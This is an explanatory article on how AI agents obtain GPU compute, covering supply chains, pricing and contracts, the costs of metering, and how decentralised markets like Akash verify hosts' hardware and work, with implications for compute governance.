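# Decentralised compute markets and the governance of GPU capacity for AI agents

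## What an AI agent runs on and who supplies it

An AI agent is an AI model that a program runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out multi-step tasks. Every step needs specialised processors, and most people who run agents buy time on them, known as compute. The sellers range from a few very large cloud companies to decentralised compute networks, which are markets where many independent owners rent out machines under shared software rules and usually take payment over a blockchain. Compute governance is the use of control over chips, data centres and cloud services to observe or shape what people do with AI. For agents, it largely concerns who can get compute and who can withdraw it.

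### GPUs, training and inference

The processor is usually a graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw video-game images, which requires doing many small calculations at once, and AI models need the same kind of computation. OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* distinguishes GPUs from chips designed for one purpose, such as Google's Tensor Processing Units, but notes that the line is blurry. The distinction matters little for supply, so "GPU" here refers to both.

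A model consists of billions of numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers by running the model over a huge body of data, and inference is running the finished model. Models read and write in text tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that inference takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each text token, and training takes about six. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 140 billion FLOP for each text token during inference.

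Training takes only three times as much computation per text token as inference, but it processes an enormous quantity of text in one continuous job. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate that a single running copy of a model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, while advanced training typically involves tens of thousands. Inference still takes most of the total computation because so many copies run at once. Sastry and colleagues cite older company estimates of inference's share of AI workloads, ranging from 60% at Google to 90% at Amazon's cloud.

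### Why an agent needs so much inference

For a chat reply, a model reads a question and writes an answer. An agent's model reads the task and chooses an action. The surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to the record, which the model rereads in full before choosing the next action. If each round adds 2,000 text tokens and the task takes 50 rounds, the final record is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read 2.55 million tokens in total (2,000 in the first round, 4,000 in the second, and so on). Doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples the total.

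In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured agents' token use and cost by running eight models four times on each of 500 software-repair problems. The average task used about 1,200 times as many text tokens as a multi-round chat about code. The text the models read added more to the cost than the text they wrote, even though providers store some of the work on text already read (caching) and charge less for it. Costs were also hard to predict. On the same problem, the most expensive run typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and in some cases it used 30 times as many text tokens. Spending more did not reliably improve results, since the expensive runs tended to open and edit the same files repeatedly.

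The multiple is smaller when measured in electricity. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published energy estimates, lists 0.34 watt-hours for a short chat answer and 150 for one task delegated to a coding agent, about 440 times as much. The agent figure is uncertain because it comes from one analyst's own usage logs, and it ranges from 60 to 290 watt-hours. Caching probably explains part of the gap between the two multiples, since one estimate in the database is that re-reading stored text uses a tenth of the energy of reading it fresh.

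*When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) cites a much lower figure from work by Panigrahy and Tyagi, in which agents used only about four times the energy of a single model call for each goal achieved. That comparison holds the task fixed, while Bahi and Bai compare a long job with a short exchange. Theirs is closer to what happens to demand when people move from chatbots to agents, because people give agents bigger jobs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that its Codex agent generates 99.8% of the text tokens its models write inside the company, and that the heaviest internal users run more than 60 hours of agent work in a day by using several agents in parallel. OpenAI sells Codex and its staff pay far less than customers to use it, so this is probably near the upper end of present use.

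### Three routes to a GPU

The program that runs the loop can run on an ordinary computer, but the model needs a GPU. The agent's operator, the person or firm that sets it running, can get access to a GPU in three ways.

On the first route, the operator uses a hosted model. A company runs the model on GPUs that it owns or rents, the agent's program exchanges text with it over the internet, and the company bills by the text token. Because the operator never holds the model's parameters, the company can close an account, reject a single request or withdraw the model from everyone. If the company rents its GPUs, its supplier can cut it off, and all its customers with it. A rule can easily leave this route out. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes duties for compute providers, but it covers only services that let customers decide what the hardware does and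 excludes ready-made hosted models.

The second route is to rent GPUs, usually by the GPU-hour, and run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot cut off access to the model, because the published file is easy to copy and the copies cannot be recalled. The compute provider can shut a customer out because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, whoever physically holds a chip controls its network connection and power supply. On a decentralised compute network, the owner of each machine, called the host, has this control, while the marketplace may be able to refuse the customer a listing or a match. A refused operator can run the same model elsewhere without much hardware. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a single server with several data-centre GPUs.

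An operator who owns the hardware doesn't depend on a compute provider. The chip's seller could have refused the sale, but after that, outsiders have cruder means of control: they can cut off the electricity or the internet connection, or a state with the legal power can seize the machines. If the owner keeps the servers in someone else's data centre, whoever runs it can also unplug them.

| Route | What the operator holds | Who can refuse or stop service | What the operator can do next |
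|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, billed by text token | An account | The model company; the compute provider beneath it; any reseller in between | Switch to another model; a model with private parameters stays out of reach without its developer's consent |
| Rented GPUs with an open-weight model | A copy of the model and a rental | The compute provider or host; any reseller or marketplace in between | Load the same model on another provider's GPUs |
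| Owned hardware | The model and the machines | The chip seller, before purchase; later the electricity or network supplier, a data-centre landlord, or the state | Move the machines, or rent |

Operators can combine routes, for example by sending hard steps to a hosted model and the rest to an open-weight model. Cutting off one supplier may then slow an agent without stopping it.

### From chip designer to user

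Several companies contribute to each GPU an agent uses, starting with the designer. Nvidia dominates GPU design, with over 80% of the market for AI GPUs according to an estimate the OECD cites. Like most designers, it owns no factories and contracts out production, nearly always to the Taiwanese firm TSMC. TSMC prints the circuits using extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply the fast memory, and advanced packaging joins memory and processor into one working part. The main steps follow this order, but *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) objects to drawing the whole process as a single line, since it also depends on design software, materials and networking equipment.

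Next, a data-centre owner installs the chips in servers and provides power, cooling and fast connections between machines. A cloud company, often the same firm, sells access to the servers, either directly or through a reseller or marketplace. The end user here is the agent's operator.

The OECD distinguishes between government-funded compute facilities, which mostly serve academic or military users; private clusters, which companies build for their own business and sometimes rent out; and public clouds, which sell on demand to anyone they accept. The largest public clouds are the hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs, such as CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda, are called neoclouds. A host on a decentralised compute network can be one person with one machine.

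One company may hold several links in the supply chain. Google designs chips, owns data centres, sells cloud services and runs hosted models, so it could refuse an operator at more than one point. Governments are mostly buyers, so a state that wants to govern compute is often a customer of the firms it would direct. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reconstructs supply relationships from public data. Its map, described there as incomplete, places chip and infrastructure suppliers furthest upstream and the United States government and its agencies among the buyers downstream.

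### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues make the standard case for compute governance. They argue that compute is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and produced by a concentrated supply chain, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to trace. They developed this argument mainly for training, and they acknowledge that it is weaker for small deployments. An agent is often a small deployment, so each of these properties needs to be re-examined for agents.

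A large fleet of agents is detectable in the way a training cluster is, but a single agent mostly is not, because it needs far less hardware. In an example from Sastry and colleagues, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts and needs a large building, heavy cooling and permits. One eight-chip server from that cluster draws 10.2 kilowatts, about as much as three or four electric kettles, and can run an agent on a sizeable open-weight model. Even if a data centre is found, outsiders cannot tell which models run there unless the owner monitors and reports. The chips may also not need to share a building. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, split inference for a model of up to 75.8 billion parameters across three GPU machines on the public internet. This was a developer's own early test of whether the traffic could flow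 at that size, and it measured output quality only on far smaller models.

Excludability means that the holder of a chip can keep others off it, and that two users cannot use the same processor time at once. This property carries over to agents best, since an agent stops immediately when its model loses its GPU. To restart it, the operator needs a few GPUs and a saved copy of the record, whereas a developer locked out of a training cluster must find thousands of linked chips. Sastry and colleagues report that even rich companies have waited months or years for large orders.

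Regulators can measure compute by counting chips and adding up operations. In training, more compute has fairly reliably produced more capable models, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used this relationship to set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for most models. The 50-round task described earlier, on a 70-billion-parameter model and without caching, takes about 3.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. An agent would have to finish about 280 million such tasks to reach the threshold, and any one of them might be harmful. Metering an agent's compute shows how much work it does, which is useful for billing and for spotting very large operations, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the agent is.

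The concentrated supply chain is the property with the strongest numerical evidence. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scores each step on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. ASML's lithography machines score 10,000, and advanced packaging, where TSMC has 90% of the market, scores 8,100. Cloud infrastructure scores 1,410, below the 1,800 at which US agencies call a market highly concentrated. Concentration is therefore much higher in the production of new chips than in cloud infrastructure, where someone could switch off a running agent. Controls on production influence who can build large clusters over the coming years but do not affect GPUs already sold. These controls may also weaken. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) considers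 monitoring chip production quite feasible but acknowledges that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

"Chokepoint" usually refers to this last property. Akimitsu takes the term from the political scientists Farrell and Newman, who argue that a state with jurisdiction over a central node in a network can deny its adversaries access. Akimitsu adds that the threat lies in losing the input altogether, since a more expensive input that makes up 1% of a product's cost hardly changes the product's price. For a running agent, the definition also has to account for alternatives. A chokepoint is a point that the agent's compute must pass through, where one party, or a few acting together, can refuse access and the operator cannot find another route in time. ASML is a chokepoint for anyone planning a new chip factory. The developer of a hosted model with private parameters is one for agents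 that depend on that model. No single cloud, however large, is a chokepoint for an open-weight model on rented GPUs unless its competitors turn away the same customer.

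## Metering and pricing GPU time

If a compute provider refuses to serve an operator, the operator can move its agent only if another provider has GPUs available at a price the operator can afford. Whether one does depends on how providers sell GPU time and how much of it other customers have already reserved.

### From request to bill

Suppose an operator wants to run an open-weight model on two H100s, Nvidia data-centre GPUs launched in 2022. The operator opens an account and adds a payment card or buys credit in advance. Most providers limit how many GPUs a new account can hold at once (its quota), because a new customer could run up a large bill and not pay it. The operator then requests a type of machine in a particular location. If the operator has a reservation, the provider has already set the GPUs aside. Otherwise, a scheduler looks for free machines that match, and the request waits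 or fails if there are none.

The provider must also prevent customers from accessing each other's data. It usually starts a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer, and gives it sole use of the two GPUs. Containers are lighter and start faster, but containers on one machine share an operating system, so a flaw in that system can expose one customer's work to another. The provider should wipe the GPUs' memory before the next customer uses them.

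Providers meter GPU time from when the machine starts until the customer releases it, so an idle GPU costs as much as a busy one. For each period, the provider records the account, machine type, location, and start and end times, with separate entries for storage and network traffic. It multiplies the hours by the hourly price, then either sends a monthly invoice or deducts the cost from prepaid credit. Some decentralised networks hold the customer's money in escrow on a blockchain. When a payment fails, the provider typically retries the card and sends warnings before stopping the machines. The shutdown also stops any agent running on them, even halfway through a task, and the provider deletes the stored data some time later.

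For a hosted model, the company counts the text tokens in each request and reply, usually charges more for text the model writes than for text it reads, and bills the account whose key came with the request. The company therefore bears the cost of idle GPUs. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of billing as universal among companies that sell access to models over the internet. It reports that weekly volume on OpenRouter, which resells many companies' models, grew from 0.4 trillion text tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026.

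### Types of contract

| Contract | What the customer pays for | Who can end it | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand | Each hour held, at the current price | The customer, at any time | A short task that needs its own model or software |
| Interruptible (often called spot) | Each hour held, at a discount | The provider, often with two minutes' notice or less; the customer, at any time | A short task that can save its progress |
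| Reserved, for months or a year | Every hour of the term, used or not | Usually neither side without a penalty | The GPUs that a fleet always keeps busy |
| Multi-year | Every hour of the term, often with part paid in advance | Usually neither side without a penalty | A large fleet with predictable demand |
| Hosted model | Text tokens read and written | The customer, at any time; the model company, under its terms of service | A short task, or one agent that runs constantly |

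A single agent uses only a small part of a GPU's capacity, so it is a poor candidate for a reservation even if it runs day and night. A large fleet of agents can fill whole GPUs, and its operator can reserve enough capacity for the quietest hours and buy the rest on demand or by the text token.

Customers who commit for longer pay much less per hour, and in return the provider gets a guaranteed income. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares prices from company disclosures in dollars per megawatt of data centre per year. Contracts of three to six months at the neocloud CoreWeave brought in about $40 million, recent three-year contracts at its rival IREN brought in over $20 million, and a set of five-year contracts brought in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. If each GPU draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, these prices are roughly $9,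 $4.60 and $2.20–4.30 per GPU-hour. The cheapest five-year deal, IREN's with Microsoft, brings in about as much over its five years as the site costs to build.

*The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by Ornn, a company that sells GPU price data, shows a milder version of the same pattern for individual chips. In August 2026, the hourly price of a five-year H100 contract was 60% of the one-month price. For the older A100, released in 2020, it was 80%. These prices are analysts' estimates, which no seller has to honour.

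Short contracts are expensive partly because the customer can leave, and in 2026 also because GPUs were scarce. An on-demand price does not guarantee that a machine is available. All on-demand capacity had sold out by April, according to 2ooks' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which summarises work by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Scarcity also made long contracts harsher. Aran Khanna, quoted in Stevens's *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* (2026), says that access to a B300, one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs, takes a two-year commitment with 25–30% paid upfront. Khanna's company insures such commitments, so it benefits when customers worry about them. If these terms are typical, a fleet operator cannot easily leave its provider, and losing that provider would do far more damage than losing an on-demand machine.

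### What a GPU-hour cost in 2026

GPU time has no single market price. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists July prices for on-demand H100s from $1.38 an hour on marketplaces and small clouds to $12.29 at hyperscalers. With a spread that wide, an average depends heavily on which prices it includes and how it weights them.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two such averages. An index of completed rentals at neoclouds was $2.74 per H100-hour on 16 October, while the median advertised on-demand price for 12–18 October was $3.53, or 29% higher. The index gives larger rentals more weight and adjusts extreme prices. The advertised median came from 36 listings by 34 providers. Pulse, a small price-data site, publishes the formula for a similar median, in which every provider counts equally regardless of how much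 it rents out.

Weighting alone can produce a gap of this size. If one provider rents out 800 GPUs at $2.50, another 150 at $3.50 and a third 50 at $4.50, the median advertised price is $3.50, but the average price per rented GPU is $2.75 because most of the rented GPUs come from the cheapest provider. Large customers may also negotiate unlisted discounts. EconoTimes warns that the two measures use different data and periods, so the 29% is not an estimate of the typical discount. Someone renting two GPUs for a month will probably pay closer to the advertised price.

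SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that combines a weighted mean of prices from clouds and marketplaces with surveys of contract prices. *The Great GPU Shortage*, also by SemiAnalysis, explains that the company polls neoclouds and buyers about one-year H100 contracts and checks their answers against actual transactions. 2ooks reports that the price by this measure rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by April 2026, and attributes the rise to coding agents, open-weight models and multi-agent systems.

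Prices kept rising into the autumn. Ornn's on-demand index for the A100 rose 20% between March and September, and its completed-rental index for the H100 rose 4.6% in the 30 days to 16 October. Prices for the newest chips seem to have risen fastest. In spring, the investor Tunguz (2026) expected the B200, another Blackwell GPU, to settle above $5 an hour over the summer. On 28 November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put it at $9.52, though on a different measure.

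By then, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* had described a sudden excess of supply. According to a Chinese news report on its findings, 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), multi-year rates for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips dropped 30–40% within a few weeks. The report attributes the drop to a new US export-control order that left a temporary surplus of chips in the United States, as well as to higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres. SpaceX, which rents out GPUs, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 per GPU-hour to $10–12. Elon Musk confirmed the cut but said that prices for large training clusters were still rising.

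Short-term prices moved less, and in both directions. Ornn's on-demand price for the B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, but the EconoTimes figure of 28 November was up 4.7% on the week. The B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, while the older H100 and H200 both rose. So the steepest reported falls were in long contracts for new chips. A plausible reason is that a multi-year price depends on what buyers expect a GPU to be worth in 2028 or 2029, so it can fall while GPUs are still scarce.

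*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic sharply lowered text-token prices while GPU rents rose. *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that use grew 79% in November from the previous month, while the average price fell 39% and spending rose only 8%. The average is weighted by volume, so it falls when customers switch to cheaper models as well as when companies cut prices. Lower token prices and higher GPU rents made hosted models more attractive in 2026 to operators who could either rent GPUs or pay by the token, and a company that hosts a model can refuse individual requests.

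### Compute futures

Price swings of this size make it hard to budget for a fleet. In August, the exchange operator CME Group (2026) announced two futures contracts based on indexes of H100 and B200 rental prices from the data firm Silicon Data. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets each contract at 730 GPU-hours, or one month's rent of one GPU, and gives 5 October as the planned first trading day, subject to regulatory review.

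At $2.74 an hour, one H100 contract represents about $2,000 of rent. An operator who expects to rent two H100s next March could buy two contracts now. If rents rise by $0.50 an hour in the meantime, the GPUs will cost $730 more for the month and the contracts will gain about $730. The contracts protect the operator only to the extent that its own rent moves with the index, and a hyperscaler's list price might not move with it at all. An index contract also doesn't reserve a GPU, so in a sold-out market like that of April 2026, its holder would have the money to rent one but find none available.

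Swaps that end in the delivery of actual compute might fill that gap. The law firm Willkie (2026) reports that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission asked about such swaps when it sought public comment on compute futures.

### The cost of an agent-hour

The 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section needs 140 gigabytes of memory, so it takes two 80-gigabyte H100s. At $2.74 each they cost $5.48 an hour, or about $3,950 for 30 days. Suppose that the pair writes 2,000 text tokens a second and that each agent uses 50. The pair then serves 40 agents at about $0.14 per agent-hour. In general:

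cost per agent-hour = (hourly rent × text tokens per second per agent) ÷ (maximum text tokens per second × share of that maximum in use)

The figure of 2,000 is an assumption, but Ornn has calculated costs from published speed tests. Generating a million text tokens on H100s with Llama-2-70B, a model of this size, costs $0.26 when the GPUs are always busy and $0.68 in a base case closer to a live service. An agent that writes 50 text tokens a second, or 180,000 an hour, therefore costs $0.05 an hour at full use and $0.12 in the base case. The assumed speed gives a cost of $0.76 per million text tokens, slightly higher than Ornn's base case. Ornn used its own rental prices from 1 September, so the match is only approximate.

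Idle time matters more than the choice of speed test, because the rent stays at $5.48 however few agents are working:

| Share of maximum output in use | Agents served on average | Cost per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | $0.14 |
| 50% | 20 | $0.27 |
| 25% | 10 | $0.55 |
| 2.5% | 1 | $5.48 |

If a hosted version of the same model cost $1.50 per million output tokens, renting GPUs would be cheaper only for an operator who kept more than about 20 agents busy all the time. An agent that spends half its time waiting for web pages to load or programs to finish counts as half an agent, though the operator can fill the gaps by running more agents on the same GPUs.

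The $0.14 figure is optimistic for agents on long tasks. It rises to $0.18 at the advertised price of $3.53, and it leaves out the cost of reading, which is most of what an agent's model does. Memory is an even tighter limit. While a model works, it keeps intermediate results for every text token in the agent's record, and in the 70-billion-parameter Llama models these take about a third of a megabyte per text token. The two H100s have 20 gigabytes left after loading the model, enough for about 60,000 text tokens across all the agents. The 50-round task from the previous section ended with a record of 100,000 text tokens, so not even one such agent would fit.

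Operators can shrink each parameter from two bytes to one, which frees another 70 gigabytes. That makes room for about five such agents at different stages of their tasks, at a cost of about $1.10 per agent-hour. Newer model designs need less memory per text token, and operators can move waiting agents' data to ordinary memory, so a well-run fleet probably costs between $0.14 and $1.10 per agent-hour.

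Agents do not need the latest hardware. Ornn puts the cost of running gpt-oss-120b at full utilisation at $0.12 per million tokens on the older A100 and $0.27 on the H100, although the two tests used different setups. This open-weight OpenAI model uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token. Among the on-demand providers Ornn tracks, customers were renting 74% of the A100s on offer in March and 90% in September.

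### How metering goes wrong

The most direct failure is an agent that gets stuck in a loop and keeps spending. If the 50-round task runs to 200 rounds, the model reads 40 million text tokens instead of 2.55 million, because it rereads the growing record each round. At an illustrative $2 per million tokens, the task costs $80 instead of $5, and the same fault in 40 agents costs $3,200. Usage reports can lag behind the spending, and many budget alerts only send a message. Prepaid credit or a hard cap stops the loss, but it also stops agents that are working properly mid-task. Managers may not know where to set the cap. Khanna claims that in some large companies 7% of users consume 83% of the text tokens, and that half the leadership doesn't know what the tokens are used for.

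A thief who copies an account's key can run agents at the owner's expense. IntuitionLabs gives Google's on-demand price for a machine with eight H100s as $88.49 an hour, so running one over a 60-hour weekend would cost the owner about $5,300. The meter records the usage correctly, but the bill goes to the owner instead of the thief. Quotas limit the loss, as do providers that notice when a little-used account suddenly reaches its quota.

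Reservations waste money less visibly, when GPUs sit idle. A customer who pays $2.74 an hour for a reserved H100 and uses it a quarter of the time pays $10.96 for each hour of use, about the same as Google's on-demand price. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that AI startups were quietly trying to rent out capacity they had over-ordered. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) adds that one of them earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business, so it was not selling because of financial distress. Resale recovers some of the rent, but the original provider may never have checked the new user.

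Interruptible machines are cheaper to rent, but repeating lost work offsets some of the savings. If an H100 costs half the usual $2.74 an hour, but a fifth of its time goes on repeating lost work, each useful hour costs $1.71 instead of $1.37. Agents recover from interruptions more easily than training runs do, because a record of 100,000 text tokens takes up less than a megabyte and the program can save it after every round. After a restart, the model has to reprocess the whole record to rebuild its working memory. Repeating actions outside the GPU is a greater danger. For example, an agent may pay an invoice twice if the machine is interrupted before the program saves the payment step.

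### Billing records as evidence

To charge correctly, a provider has to record who is paying, how many GPUs they hold, where and for how long. Because the provider already keeps these records for accounting and disputes, they are the easiest data to use for oversight. But they were designed for invoicing and are coarse. Two H100s held for 30 days appear as 1,440 GPU-hours whether they served one agent, 40 agents or none. A hosted-model company has finer data because it measures the text in each request, which grows with each round of an agent's work. But if a customer has resold its servers or lost its key, the account is not in the name of the person running the agent.

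## Trading GPU time on a decentralised network

On a decentralised compute network, hosts bid for each job, and a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, records the prices and payments. No single company sets the price or keeps the accounts. The public documentation for Akash Network, whose main developer is Overclock Labs, is detailed enough to follow a rental from start to finish.

### One rental, from order to refund

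Suppose an operator needs an H100 for a day and will pay up to $2 an hour. Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* describes how to request one. The operator writes a file listing the software to run, the hardware it needs and the maximum price, then submits it with a deposit. The network holds the deposit in escrow and releases it only as the host earns it. Deposits are in ACT, a credit worth about one dollar. Customers buy ACT by card or by destroying ("burning") AKT, the network's blockchain-based digital currency.

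The order stays open for about five minutes. Akash Network's *Provider Service Overview* explains that each host runs software that watches for new orders, checks them against its free hardware and calculates a bid. This is a reverse auction, in which sellers compete for one buyer. According to older Akash Network documentation, hosts must also include a refundable deposit of 5 AKT with each bid, partly for security.

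Say three hosts bid $1.40, $1.50 and $1.80 an hour. The operator can accept any bid, and chooses the one at $1.50 because that host has a better record. Accepting the bid creates a lease, which fixes the price and reserves the GPU. The operator then sends detailed instructions directly to the host, and the software usually starts within a minute. The blockchain publicly shows which account rented from which host and at what price, but the account doesn't have to be linked to a name, and the detailed instructions never appear there.

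The blockchain adds a block about every six seconds, or 600 an hour, and the host earns an instalment with each one. At $1.50 an hour, each instalment is a quarter of a cent, and a $36 deposit lasts 24 hours. If the operator closes the lease after ten hours, the host has earned $15 and the operator gets $21 back. If nobody tops up the deposit, the software stops as soon as the money runs out, and Akash sends no warning. The host can also close the lease early. The operator then gets the unspent money back but loses the machine.

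Escrow protects the host from unpaid bills and limits what a runaway agent can spend. It doesn't protect the customer from a bad machine, because instalments continue while the lease is open, however slowly the GPU runs. The customer's main remedy is to close the lease and hold another auction.

Hosts receive ACT and exchange it for AKT at the market price. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, which summarises a report by the research firm Messari, describes how this links rentals to the supply of AKT. If AKT costs $0.60, buying $36 of ACT burns 60 AKT. If the price has risen to $0.75 when the host exchanges the ACT, the network issues 48 AKT. If it has fallen to $0.45, the network issues 80, which dilutes everyone else's holdings. The rental is priced in dollars for both the customer and the host throughout.

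AKT holders vote on the network's rules. Daodu's *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* (2026) reports that they approved moving AKT to Solana, another blockchain, in a vote that ended on 2 November. Moving the marketplace needs a separate vote, which has no date yet. In *Akash Unveils Akash Forwards, Bringing Commodity-Style Forward Trading to AI Compute* (2026), Overclock Labs announces forward contracts that, unlike CME's index futures, are to end in the delivery of GPU capacity.

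### Other ways to organise the market

Vast.ai is an ordinary company that runs a marketplace for independent hosts. Hosts set their prices and customers pay in dollars. For interruptible machines, customers bid against each other and the highest bidder gets the GPU. The company can bar a customer from the whole marketplace by closing their account, whereas on Akash each host decides whether to bid on a customer's job.

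Ratio1's own white paper, *RATIO1* (Damian, Bleotiu and colleagues, 2025), compares the network's hosts to franchisees because each must pass an identity check and hold a licence, without which the software won't start. Hosts earn crypto-tokens for being online and fees for doing jobs.

On some networks the customer pays for a result. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes Bittensor as a way to define many markets that share one crypto-token. In one of them, participants trained language models on their own machines and earned rewards for submitting good parameters. If scoring a result takes little computation, the buyer doesn't need to know which GPU produced it, but participants may learn to optimise for the test. Results are also easy to check in Render's main business, computer graphics, because a customer can look at the finished image.

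Rewards for being online attract hosts before there are enough customers to support them. They also give people a reason to make a cheap machine look like an expensive one, since it can earn money without ever running a job. On Akash, a host that misrepresents its hardware has to win a lease before it can earn anything, and the customer may notice.

### Checking the hardware

A proposal to Akash's voters, shown on the website Polkachu, separates verifying that a GPU is genuine and assigned to the job from verifying that it ran the program correctly. The hardware is hard to verify remotely because the host controls the machine that reports on it.

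Akash Network's plan for verifying hosts ranks the possible deceptions by difficulty. The easiest are intercepting the reporting software's requests and replacing the system files it reads. A more skilled host can alter the operating system's kernel, run the reporting software in a virtual machine that presents fake hardware, or modify the firmware. A host with eight real GPUs can also advertise all eight while other customers are using four of them.

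The plan combines several defences, such as reading the hardware directly and comparing different sources of information. As a last resort, an auditor runs a real workload on the GPU and measures its speed. Software can't make a slow GPU fast, but a host might pass this benchmark by forwarding the work to a better machine during the test. At the higher trust levels, auditors would also run tests while customers are using the machine, to catch hosts that have promised more capacity than they have. A benchmark also establishes only the GPU's minimum speed. A host could slow down an H100 and pass it off as an A100, which would mislead a regulator counting advanced chips, even though no customer would be cheated.

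The plan sorts hosts into five levels. The lowest requires only registration. The next requires a known operator and signed software, and the middle level adds tests of the hardware and its location. The fourth requires at least 99% uptime over 90 days, and the highest requires an on-site audit. From the middle level up, hosts must also post a bond in AKT, which they can lose for misstating their hardware. Auditors would charge the hosts they assess, which gives them a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the plan requires auditors to post bonds too and cancels two auditors' verdicts if they differ by more than one level.

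In July 2026, Overclock Labs' *Core Engineering* (2026) reported that the blockchain still gave customers no trustworthy signal of a host's quality or authenticity. The company had spent 290 hours on the new system in the previous quarter. The existing system relies on people to audit hosts, which Akash Network's *Hardware Verification using Trusted Execution* acknowledges is difficult at scale.

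The best-known case of suspected fake hardware involves io.net, a network that rewarded hosts for connecting GPUs. In April 2024 it was introducing a test for counterfeit GPUs when attackers altered the records of devices on the network. Its count of active GPUs dropped from about 600,000 to 10,000. According to the company, the missing machines included real GPUs whose owners had not restarted them after a security update, so the drop doesn't measure how many were fake.

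### Checking the work

A host with a real H100 can still cheat customers who buy finished answers by running a smaller model or a heavily compressed copy to save money, because those customers see only text. Customers who rent a whole machine load the model themselves, although the host still controls the hardware.

The simplest check is to give the same job to a second host and compare the results. A mismatch doesn't show which host is at fault, so the customer needs a third run. Repeating every job doubles the cost. Repeating a random 5% adds only 5%, and a host that cheats on all of 50 jobs has about an 8% chance of escaping detection (0.95<sup>50</sup>). A bond that the host forfeits if caught can make even one attempt unprofitable. If cheating saves a host $1.20 per job and the customer checks one job in 20, any bond above $24 makes the expected loss larger than the gain.

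Running a job again on a second host fails as a check if one person owns both hosts, or if the second host copies the first one's answer. Repeating an agent's whole task could also, for example, send the same email twice, so the checker has to repeat only the model's part, using the saved record with the original results from each tool.

Even honest hosts can produce different outputs for the same job, because computers round numbers and the order of operations affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different GPUs may add numbers in different orders, and a tiny difference can change one text token and then everything after it. Software can prevent this by fixing the order, but this usually makes it slower.

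Once honest hosts produce identical results, a network can settle disputes without repeating the whole job. Two hosts that disagree compare their records at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and continue until they find the first step on which they differ. A referee then repeats only that step. For a job of a million steps, the search takes about 20 comparisons. Gensyn, a network for machine-learning jobs, has built its verification system around this method. At least one honest party still has to repeat the work to notice an error, and the host is not paid until the challenge period ends. An agent may act on a false answer before then.

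A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that hides a workload from the machine's operator. As the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) explains, the device has a unique built-in key certified by the manufacturer. It uses the key to sign a statement of the software it has loaded, and the customer checks the signature before sending any data. This process, called attestation, proves that a genuine chip loaded the stated software. If the statement also includes a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters, the customer knows which model the host loaded. A flaw in the software can still leak data or produce wrong answers.

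Akash Network's *Confidential Compute via Kata Containers* lets customers request a TEE on the CPU (the main processor) alone or on both the CPU and GPU. Overclock Labs calls this "production-grade" support, but in July its proposal linked to only one host where the feature was live. Simplify's *Akash Network*, a repost of the network's own account, says that its demonstration isolates the workload but performs no attestation, so a customer would have to trust the host's claim that the protection was on.

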